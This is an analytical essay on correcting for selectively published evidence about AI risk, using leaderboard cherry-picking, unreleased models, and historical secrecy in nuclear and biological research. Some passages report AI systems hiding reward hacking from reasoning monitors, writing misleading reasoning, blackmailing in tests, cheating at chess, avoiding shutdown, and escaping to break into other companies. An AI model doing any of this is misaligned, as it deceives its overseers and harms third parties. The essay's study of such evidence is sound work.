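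Readers who apply this to people warning about AI need to be more careful, because a speaker may have picked the least hazardous argument on purpose. Suppose that a weak argument for danger is always available if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it is not, and that people who have stronger arguments never publish them. Then a reader who hears only the weak argument can't tell whether a stronger one exists. The weak argument is still some evidence, and in this example it should raise a reader's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 26%. A critic who says "if that's the best they have, there can't be much to it" assumes that they published their best argument.

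### Flerov and the Space Shuttle

One successful argument from silence concerned the atomic bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything hitting them. Early in 1942, Flerov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found nothing in the American journals about his discovery and nothing new about fission. The leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

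Flerov was right, and the conditions for his inference were unusually good. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938, with about a hundred papers in the following year. Continued research would have produced more papers, which physicists would normally have rushed to publish in the journals Flerov was checking. The war had moved some physicists to other work, such as radar, but that didn't easily explain why nobody was writing about fission.

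Flerov could infer less from the silence about how far the Americans had got. American physicists had agreed to hold back papers on fission in 1940, when their government's effort was still small. A reader who noticed the gap then and inferred a huge bomb project would have been about two years early. Soviet spies had also already reported on British plans for a bomb, so Flerov's letter was not the government's only clue.

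The Soviet inference that the American Space Shuttle must have a secret use was less successful. The promised savings depended on the Shuttle flying about once a week. Soviet specialists doubted that it would and looked for a military purpose. Some feared that a Shuttle could dip over Moscow and drop a nuclear weapon. In 1976 the Soviet Union decided to build its own shuttle, Buran, which flew once, without a crew, in 1988.

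The Shuttle did have some secret military uses. The US Air Force had influenced the size of its cargo bay and the shape of its wings, and it later carried secret military satellites, so the Soviet specialists were right to suspect a military interest. They also had other reasons to build Buran, including a wish to match whatever the Americans had. But no hidden use explained the implausible American figures. NASA had needed the programme to look cheap to win political support. Its forecasts were far too optimistic, and the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

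Flerov and the Soviet specialists both reasoned from something that was missing, but what the specialists noticed has an innocent explanation much more often. Scientists hardly ever abandon the most exciting subject in their field all at once, so when they appeared to, they were probably keeping their work secret. Governments often justify expensive projects with poor figures, and usually they aren't hiding a better reason. The specialists should have asked how many other American programmes had costs that made no sense.

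Outsiders draw both kinds of inference about AI. Someone who sees companies spending more than their public plans seem to justify may conclude that they have private evidence that AGI is near. This resembles the Shuttle specialists' reasoning, and ordinary optimism or fear of falling behind a rival would explain the spending just as well. The case would be closer to Flerov's if several laboratories stopped publishing on one promising method within a few months of each other but kept publishing on everything else. It would still be weaker than his, because laboratories would also stop publishing on a method that merely made money.

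## Reading selective release

AI companies publish some of their test results, and people who worry about AI publish examples of models behaving badly. Both usually have more material than they publish. Selective release means publishing some results and holding back others from the same body of work. Readers can often estimate how far this has shifted the published picture without suspecting anyone of lying.

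### The best of ten

Suppose a model would answer 20% of a large pool of harmful requests, and a tester estimates that rate by sending it 100 requests picked at random from the pool. Luck in the choice of requests gives the result a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of 4 percentage points. If a company runs the test ten times with fresh requests and publishes only the lowest result, it will report about 14% on average. A critic who does the same but publishes only the highest will report about 26% on average, and both will have accurately described a real test of the same model.

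The size of the shift can be calculated because such results roughly follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, about 93.3% of results are less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten results are below that level is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. So the highest of ten has about a 50% chance of being more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and its mean position is 1.54 standard deviations above.

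| Tests run | Average position of the most extreme result, in standard deviations | Lowest result in the example | Highest result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 18% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14% | 26% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10% | 30% |

Going from one test to ten shifts the published figure more than going from ten to a hundred. A reader who knows that the publisher picked the best result, but not how many there were, can therefore make a useful correction. Selection shifts the figure less when each test is bigger. With 10,000 requests per test, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points, and picking the best of ten gains only about 0.6. In theory, unravelling would force a company to publish the other nine results, but only if readers know the company has them.

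### Twenty-seven versions of Llama

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site scores and ranks the models based on these votes, and AI companies like to advertise a high rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the launch of Llama 4, plus another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

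Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. But anyone can check their arithmetic, and part of it needs correcting. They ran a simulation to estimate how much a company gains by choosing the best of several versions. They give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 is on average higher than the best of 10. By the arithmetic in the table, the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the second requires only about 27.

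LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

A small experiment suggests a figure in between. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was only noise, but choosing the best result takes advantage of that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, each score had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best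 of 27 about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure is lower partly because scores based on more votes are less noisy.

Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, and testing is a sensible way to find the best of several different models, as LMArena also points out. The more the versions differ in true quality relative to the noise in their scores, the more of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real, and the other half will tend to disappear in a retest. Outsiders can't calculate this for Llama 4 because Singh and colleagues never saw the private versions' scores.

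The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address the cherry-picking. He said the missing scores would have helped people judge how good companies are at building models. A company whose 27 versions all score well has a more reliable method than one with a single success. LMArena has since said that it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release, if the company tested more than ten models at once. This is a good remedy because votes cast after the company chose its model can't have influenced the choice. Readers should likewise give more weight to a safety test run after the company had settled on a model than to the test it used to choose the model.

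A model's high rank on Chatbot Arena is weak evidence of how dangerous it is, because visitors vote for answers they like. But companies have similar incentives to be selective about other tests. A company that chooses which results to publish will tend to make its models look more capable than they are on tests of general skill, and less able or less willing to do harm on safety tests.

### Choosing the alarming examples

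People who want to warn about AI have the opposite incentive. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming" depends too heavily on striking examples. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The researchers compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

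A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers noted such feats but did not work out how often these combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would act as an interpreter for wild apes. He eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. In his most famous sentence, which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

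Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in AI research. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI has not published the transcript, so outsiders can't tell what hints the model received. In another study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee to protect its goal, but the researchers had closed off its other options and put it under strong pressure.

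Some experiments also owe much of their effect to the story around them. Researchers have told models both to complete a task at all costs and to shut themselves down, then reported that the models sometimes avoided shutdown. The critics suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better, which might make it waver in the same way without anyone calling it a threat to humanity.

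The critics accept some of this work. One study reported that a model called o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and they agree that this shows cheating. But they object to the study's definition of a hack, which also included unexpected moves, since a model can make a bad move without trying to cheat. They blame part of the problem on the researchers' expectations, because most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group who think AGI may be near, and worried people may be too quick to see worrying behaviour.

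One of the studies they criticise, in which a model concealed an insider trade from its manager, describes its result as an "existence proof" and not an estimate of how often this happens. That partly answers the criticism, because an example found by searching can be good evidence that something is possible. If a model does something in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a researcher who reads 5,000 has a 39% chance of finding a case, and no chance if the model never does it. A genuine case therefore shows that the rate is above zero, however hard the researcher looked for it. But it leaves the rate almost completely open, because a researcher who reads 5,000 conversations would nearly always find at least one case whether the rate were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

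Even a low rate can matter for widely used systems. If a model carries out ten million tasks a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would occur a thousand times a day. But an example works as an existence proof only if it really is a case of the behaviour in question. If researchers more or less told the model what to do, they have shown only that it follows instructions.

Events in 2026 weakened the objection that misbehaviour occurs only in contrived stories. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, lists several from AI companies' own tests. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and they had also got into another firm's systems. Claude models that Anthropic was testing broke into three companies. The victims were real, and the developers would much rather have avoided the break-ins. Critics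 are still right to ask for rates, because the break-ins have to be compared with the number of similar tests in which nothing went wrong.

### Bad news from the company itself

Google published an unflattering finding along with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor it for signs of trouble. The model learned from the penalty to write less about its shortcuts, but it kept taking them.

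Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not produce any model Google offers to the public. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

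Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process. In that run, the amount the model wrote about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Training had made the first model's written reasoning a censored sample, so someone who monitored it by searching for talk of hacking would have concluded that the model was behaving better, when it was probably hacking more.

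A company has an obvious reason to publish good news about its oversight, whether or not the news is accurate, but much less reason to invent a story about damaging that oversight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would publish the claim "our monitoring works" 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, perhaps because its own tests had misled it. That gives the claim a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that the company would publish "this kind of training damages monitoring" 10% of the time if that were true and 0.5% of the time if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. A reader who had thought either claim 20% likely should raise that to 33% after reading the good news and to 83% after reading the bad news. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two publication rates, so the bad news is strong evidence even though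 the company would rarely publish it.

How far this applies to Google depends on how damaging the admission was. An accident in a small run that led to no product is less embarrassing than one in a model with millions of users. Google also used the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which makes the company look careful. The admission was therefore only partly against its interest. It still deserves more trust than a general assurance, because it contains specific figures that other laboratories can try to reproduce, and Google would be embarrassed if they couldn't.

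An admission is also better evidence that a problem exists than that there are no worse ones, because people sometimes admit only the smaller fault. Readers of Google's account should be fairly confident that penalising a model's reasoning can hide its hacks, but they have learned little about what other accidents Google has had.

The same test applies to critics and campaigners. Summerfield and colleagues say that catastrophic risks from AI deserve to be taken seriously, and they work for a body that studies them. They had little to gain by finding the evidence for scheming weak, so their criticism deserves more weight than the same criticism from a company selling the models. A statement such as "our new model may be too dangerous to release" may be closer to a boast than to the confession it resembles.

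### Models the public cannot use

Companies keep their newest models private for a time and sometimes release only the models' output. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt each.

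So the public saw the results from about 9% of the problems. This is selection on a larger scale than Meta's, but it does less harm because a proof is either valid or not. A leaderboard score depends partly on luck, and the best of many scores depends on it heavily. A correct proof stays correct however many other problems the model failed to solve. The failures matter only for judging how reliable the model is, and the total number of problems helps the reader do that. The model solved or advanced about one in eleven, usually at the first attempt, which is rather impressive.

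The manuscripts are strong evidence about capability but much weaker evidence about danger. They showed that OpenAI had a model that could do original mathematics on a scale that would have occupied many mathematicians. A reader can infer that powerful AI is nearer than the public models suggest, and that an unreleased model might also be better at tasks such as hacking or AI research, which need some of the same skills. But a proof does not show whether people could stop the model that wrote it from doing something they did not want.

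In *AI employees sound alarm*, a November report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer think it safe to release them. They said the models were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released, and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

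The claim that the companies' internal models are more powerful than the public ones has good support that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

The claim about danger depends more on who was willing to talk. Employees who think everything is under control have little reason to contact a reporter. Suppose the two companies had 8,000 employees between them and only 1% thought the models unsafe to release. That would be 80 people, more than enough to supply two dozen sources. The report is therefore good evidence that such a group exists, but poor evidence of its size. The summer petition for slower development, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, is a better guide to how widespread concern is, although it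 didn't cover whether any particular model was safe. But talking to reporters has become riskier since OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, so some worried employees have surely kept quiet.

The details also differ from the headline, in which employees call the models too powerful "to ever release". Some insiders think the control problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Mills gives no failure rates or descriptions of individual tests. Google's training run makes the part about hidden reasoning more believable, because it shows one way training can produce such reasoning, but that run was at a different company.

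An OpenAI spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the responses Mills reports, neither company denied what the sources had said.

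When a company doesn't deny claims about its secret models, that is some evidence for the claims, and more so for claims about danger than for claims about power. A company is happy to let people believe that its secret models are brilliant. It has less reason to let them believe that it can't control those models, particularly if, like Anthropic, it has recently sold shares to the public. If the claims about control were baseless, the company could easily have denied them. But spokespeople often answer a different question from the one they were asked, so the lack of a denial is only weak evidence.

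Anthropic's answer also affects what a reader should conclude from a decision not to release a model. Withholding a model reduces the danger of criminals using it, but does much less about the danger of it escaping its developers' control. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies' published tests may also describe conditions that don't apply inside the company. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, told reporters in September that companies often run their internal models without the usual safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not say which. According to Gioino, OpenAI said it deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked the three companies.

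Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since safeguards can hide what a model can do. But a published safety figure can be misleading if it was measured with safeguards on and the company uses the model with them off. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 100 long tasks, and the safeguards on the public version stop 19 of every 20 attempts. A test of the public version will find about one successful attempt in 2,000 tasks. The same number of tasks inside the company, with the safeguards off, will produce about 20. The published figure is accurate for customers but is a poor guide to the risk from the company's own use of the model.

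If companies reserve their best models for internal use, as some of the people Mills spoke to have discussed, more of the published evidence will concern weaker systems running under safer conditions. That evidence would give an increasingly outdated picture of what AI can do and would be a poor guide to how well companies control it. The public would also have fewer chances to notice these problems, because outside researchers couldn't test the unreleased models.

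### Six draws, some of them hidden

People can know that someone has selected the evidence and still fail to correct for it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. In each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant estimated their average. The participant first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.

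A computerised source then showed all of the other five numbers that were on the same side of 100 as the participant's guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added randomly chosen numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. So someone who had guessed "above" could work out that any hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70.

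In one task, a participant who saw 150 and guessed "above" was then shown 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 brings the total to 660 and the average to 110, which happened to be exactly right. The median estimate was 120. In a comparison group, the screen also showed a 70 for each hidden number, and the median estimate was 110. The two groups had the same information and differed only in whether they had to remember the numbers that were not on the screen.

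Enke measured the error on a scale from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. Across three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants were best described by a score of 0 or 1. Few consistently made a partial correction. The other 40% mostly changed their approach from task to task, and on average they also gave too little weight to the hidden numbers.

Many of Enke's participants seem not to have thought about the missing numbers at all. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% answered correctly when asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. Many also ignored hidden numbers in a version where the computer had hidden them at random, which left no slant to correct. Practice did not help much. One group did six extra tasks first and learned the true average each time, but made about as many errors as the others. Feedback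 had worked better for the receivers in the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, perhaps because they had many more rounds and saw the exact number the sender had hidden.

Participants neglected the hidden numbers more when the sums were harder, even though they spent longer on them. In two versions of the task, every hidden number was 70 whenever the participant had guessed "above". The visible high numbers were all 130 in the easy version, and numbers such as 104 and 148 in the hard one. Correcting for the hidden numbers took the same step in both versions.

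Participants made smaller errors on average when Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen, telling them to also pay attention to the numbers the source did not show. The median error fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Enke estimates that the hint removed about half of the effect of hiding the numbers. Some participants still got it wrong, and they had a much easier task than readers of AI news, who rarely know how many results exist or what rule was used to choose which ones to publish.

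A reader of a safety report can list every result that ought to exist and write a guess next to each missing one. Suppose a company has said that it runs six tests of how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, but publishes only four results: 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%, which average 3%. If results the company previously withheld and later disclosed averaged 12%, the reader should guess 12% for each of the two missing results, which raises the average to 6%. Readers may be unable to tell from a list of four good results that six tests were run, whereas blacked-out passages in a risk report at least show them where something is missing.

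The method works on alarming evidence too. A researcher who posts three transcripts of a model lying may have read 30 transcripts or 30,000. The model lied in at least 10% of the conversations in the first case, but perhaps in as few as 0.01% in the second. If the researcher doesn't say how many transcripts they read, the reader should ask, or treat the three only as evidence that the model can lie.

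It is best to write down what a safety report leaves out before reading its results closely. Enke's participants forgot the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones took more effort to process. The report for a new model can run to a hundred pages of tables, which could make readers forget what is missing in the same way.

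## Cases in which withheld material later came out

Outsiders can check their guesses about withheld material when it comes out or its holders say what became of it. Some cases come from AI, and others from biology and nuclear physics, where people have kept dangerous secrets for longer.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies alignment, the problem of making powerful AI do what people intend. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute would keep most of its results internal. Staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director,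 told Axios that the step would at least produce data on its consequences.

Only some of Soares's reasons for withholding research concerned danger. MIRI was looking for clearer concepts for thinking about alignment, and he could not predict whether those concepts would also help people build more powerful AI. If they turned out like interval arithmetic, which tracks errors by calculating with upper and lower limits but does not make computers faster, MIRI should spread them widely. But they might turn out like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of systems that can. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share.

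His other reasons were more mundane. Explaining half-finished ideas took time, and few outsiders wanted them. Soares compared MIRI's work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. He also wrote that MIRI's current insights were not of much practical use, so a careful reader would not have inferred that MIRI had a store of powerful discoveries. The policy covered dull results as well as exciting ones, so outsiders could infer little about the quality of MIRI's research from the fact that it was unpublished.

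Donors still had to decide whether to fund work they couldn't see. In late 2019, someone who reviewed AI safety organisations for potential donors accepted that the subject might require extreme secrecy, but listed other possible explanations for MIRI's. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. The staff's obvious intelligence did not settle the matter, because talented groups have often spent years in isolation on pointless work. The reviewer also worried that hiding the best research would make the whole field look unproductive.

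The reviewer complained both that MIRI's research might be worthless and that MIRI was hiding the field's best work. Donors who don't know which is true can reasonably worry about both, though a defender of MIRI found the combination funny. The defender also had better arguments. MIRI had once spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, so its caution predated the new policy and probably wasn't a cover for a lack of results. Few outsiders had checked MIRI's research even when it was open. Soares had also said that the closed work had solved an early version of a known problem.

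Donors also had MIRI's own account from December 2019, which described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. The reviewer gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect how keen an organisation is to sell itself. The defender found a somewhat negative report more believable than a glowing one would have been, which seems right for an organisation that depends on donations. Suppose a donor thought there was a 30% chance that MIRI had important findings. If the donor also thought MIRI would write such a lukewarm report 20% of the time if it had them and 60% of the time if it did not, the report should have lowered the donor's estimate to about 13%.

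A year later, MIRI (2020) answered much of the question. Soares wrote that the closed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had sought new foundations for AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments developers use to train today's models. He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year on this and other work.

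A lack of publishable results is the reviewer's explanation that comes closest to what happened, but nothing suggests that MIRI adopted secrecy to hide it. A MIRI employee later gave a similar personal view in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, saying that a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. That push may not be exactly the project Soares meant, which began in 2017. The employee saw a clear success in MIRI's research on the foundations of agency, many of whose ideas had entered wider discussion.

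MIRI had been working in private on a possible remedy for AI risk, so the project's failure should have made anyone who was counting on a secret solution more worried. Most of the research remains unpublished, so outsiders still can't judge how close the project came to succeeding.

### The 2019 forecast in hindsight

The 2019 dispute about short timelines began when an unnamed AI organisation claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, for reasons that were largely secret. One person who heard the claim called it a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Although outsiders could not check the secret reasons, they can check the forecast itself in 2039. It already looks much better than its critics expected, given the progress in AI since 2019.

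When an organisation's forecast comes true, this is much weaker evidence for its secret reasons than for the forecast itself, especially if people could have reached the same forecast without those reasons. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the organisation had good secret reasons. The forecast had an 80% chance of coming true if it did, and a 40% chance if it didn't, because AI was improving anyway. If the forecast comes true, the chance that the reasons were good rises from 20% to 33%. But if public trends already made the forecast 70% likely to come true without good secret reasons, the chance rises only to 22%.

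Someone would have to read the reasons to judge them. If they included a detailed account of how language models would improve as companies spent more on training, recent progress would support them strongly. If they relied on some other technique, the organisation may have been right by luck. Private work can easily concern a different technique. MIRI's own project, for example, avoided gradient descent, the method behind most of the progress that followed. This doesn't discredit MIRI's forecasts, because MIRI wanted a safer route to AGI, and Soares said in 2018 that the easiest route might be through deep learning. But people with inside knowledge of one line of research may know nothing special about the line that succeeds.

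### Two models held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). The company released only a much smaller version, citing concerns about malicious uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw this as an attempt to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing up the hints.

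OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps were meant to give people time to study the risks and benefits at each stage. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Other people could build what OpenAI was withholding, but they were usually quiet about it too, so most outsiders had no way to count them.

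In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing so.

The early alarm therefore looks overdone. Still, the public had access only to the smaller versions until then, so the lack of misuse could not show that the full model would have been harmless in February. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. In one of the more worrying results, 72% of a survey group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had selected some of the samples, to imitate how a propagandist would work, so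 the survey measured what the model could do with an editor's help.

OpenAI also withheld the model to set an example, which made its decision weaker evidence of danger. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The company kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to finish testing the process. An organisation that wants practice in withholding dangerous models will sometimes withhold one that is only mildly worrying.

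Readers who remembered GPT-2 had some reason for doubt when Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Later evidence has been much more favourable to Anthropic's claim. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

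The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure this strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving 128 bits of strength would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to a September 2026 article on the website PostQuantum.com. The withdrawal went against their interests, so it is better evidence than Anthropic's account.

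Unlike the 2019 forecast, this case shows fairly directly what was withheld. Anthropic withheld a model because of its abilities, and the same model later showed a closely related ability. But one success doesn't show how often the model succeeds, and it bears on the harm the model could do, not on whether people could control it. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so Anthropic could publish the attack without exposing anyone. A similar flaw in a widely used system would have been much harder to publish, and outsiders might not have heard about it for a long time.

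### A poison and a bird flu

In 2013, scientists investigating a case of infant botulism reported a new form of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it, so the scientists, with the journal's agreement, published their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019), withholding the sequence made it harder for a criminal to produce the toxin, but also prevented many other laboratories from working on a treatment or checking the claim. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins did neutralise it.

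But the original scientists were not entirely wrong. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, describes the toxin as a hybrid of two known types, A and F. Existing antitoxins neutralise it 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they do standard toxins. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* adds that antitoxin against type A works but antitoxin against type F does not. This matters to doctors because antitoxin is the only drug that makes botulism milder and shorter (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016, *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*).

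The alarming claim about type H was public from the start, but the scientists withheld what others needed to test it, so for a time the published evidence made the danger look greater than it was. Rules about dangerous information can have this effect even when everyone acts responsibly, because a frightening summary is usually safer to publish than the data that might refute it.

Secrecy affected public understanding of bird flu differently. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his laboratory had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States and Japan, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended against publishing their papers in full. By then, the public knew that the experiments had worked, but not exactly how, or what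 the altered viruses did to the animals.

People had reason to fear a virus that spread like ordinary flu and killed half the people who caught it. Lewis and colleagues report 454 deaths among 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections. They give the death rate as 58%, but those figures work out to 53%. Even 53% is probably too high a death rate for all infections, because people with mild illness are less likely to get tested.

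Both papers came out in 2012 and confirmed that a few genetic changes could let bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. But the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic strain, did not kill his ferrets either. Before publication, people had combined the spread of the altered viruses in ferrets with the death rate of the natural virus in humans.

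The papers were not reassuring. Ferrets are an imperfect guide to people, but Lewis and colleagues note that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had them all. Scientists who favoured publication wanted to know which changes to watch for in wild birds, while opponents feared that the same details would help an attacker. The two sides still disagree.

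### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb, raised the possibility that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until all the air had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this wouldn't happen, and the work continued in secret.

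Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the detailed argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Their main reassurance was that very hot air loses energy as radiation faster than fusion can replace it. They deliberately made assumptions that favoured ignition, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin fell to a factor of about 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs then under consideration could produce. They nevertheless called for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

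The US government kept this report classified for many years, but the worry still became public. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project. In her account, the physicists would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but they calculated that it was slightly less. Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance.

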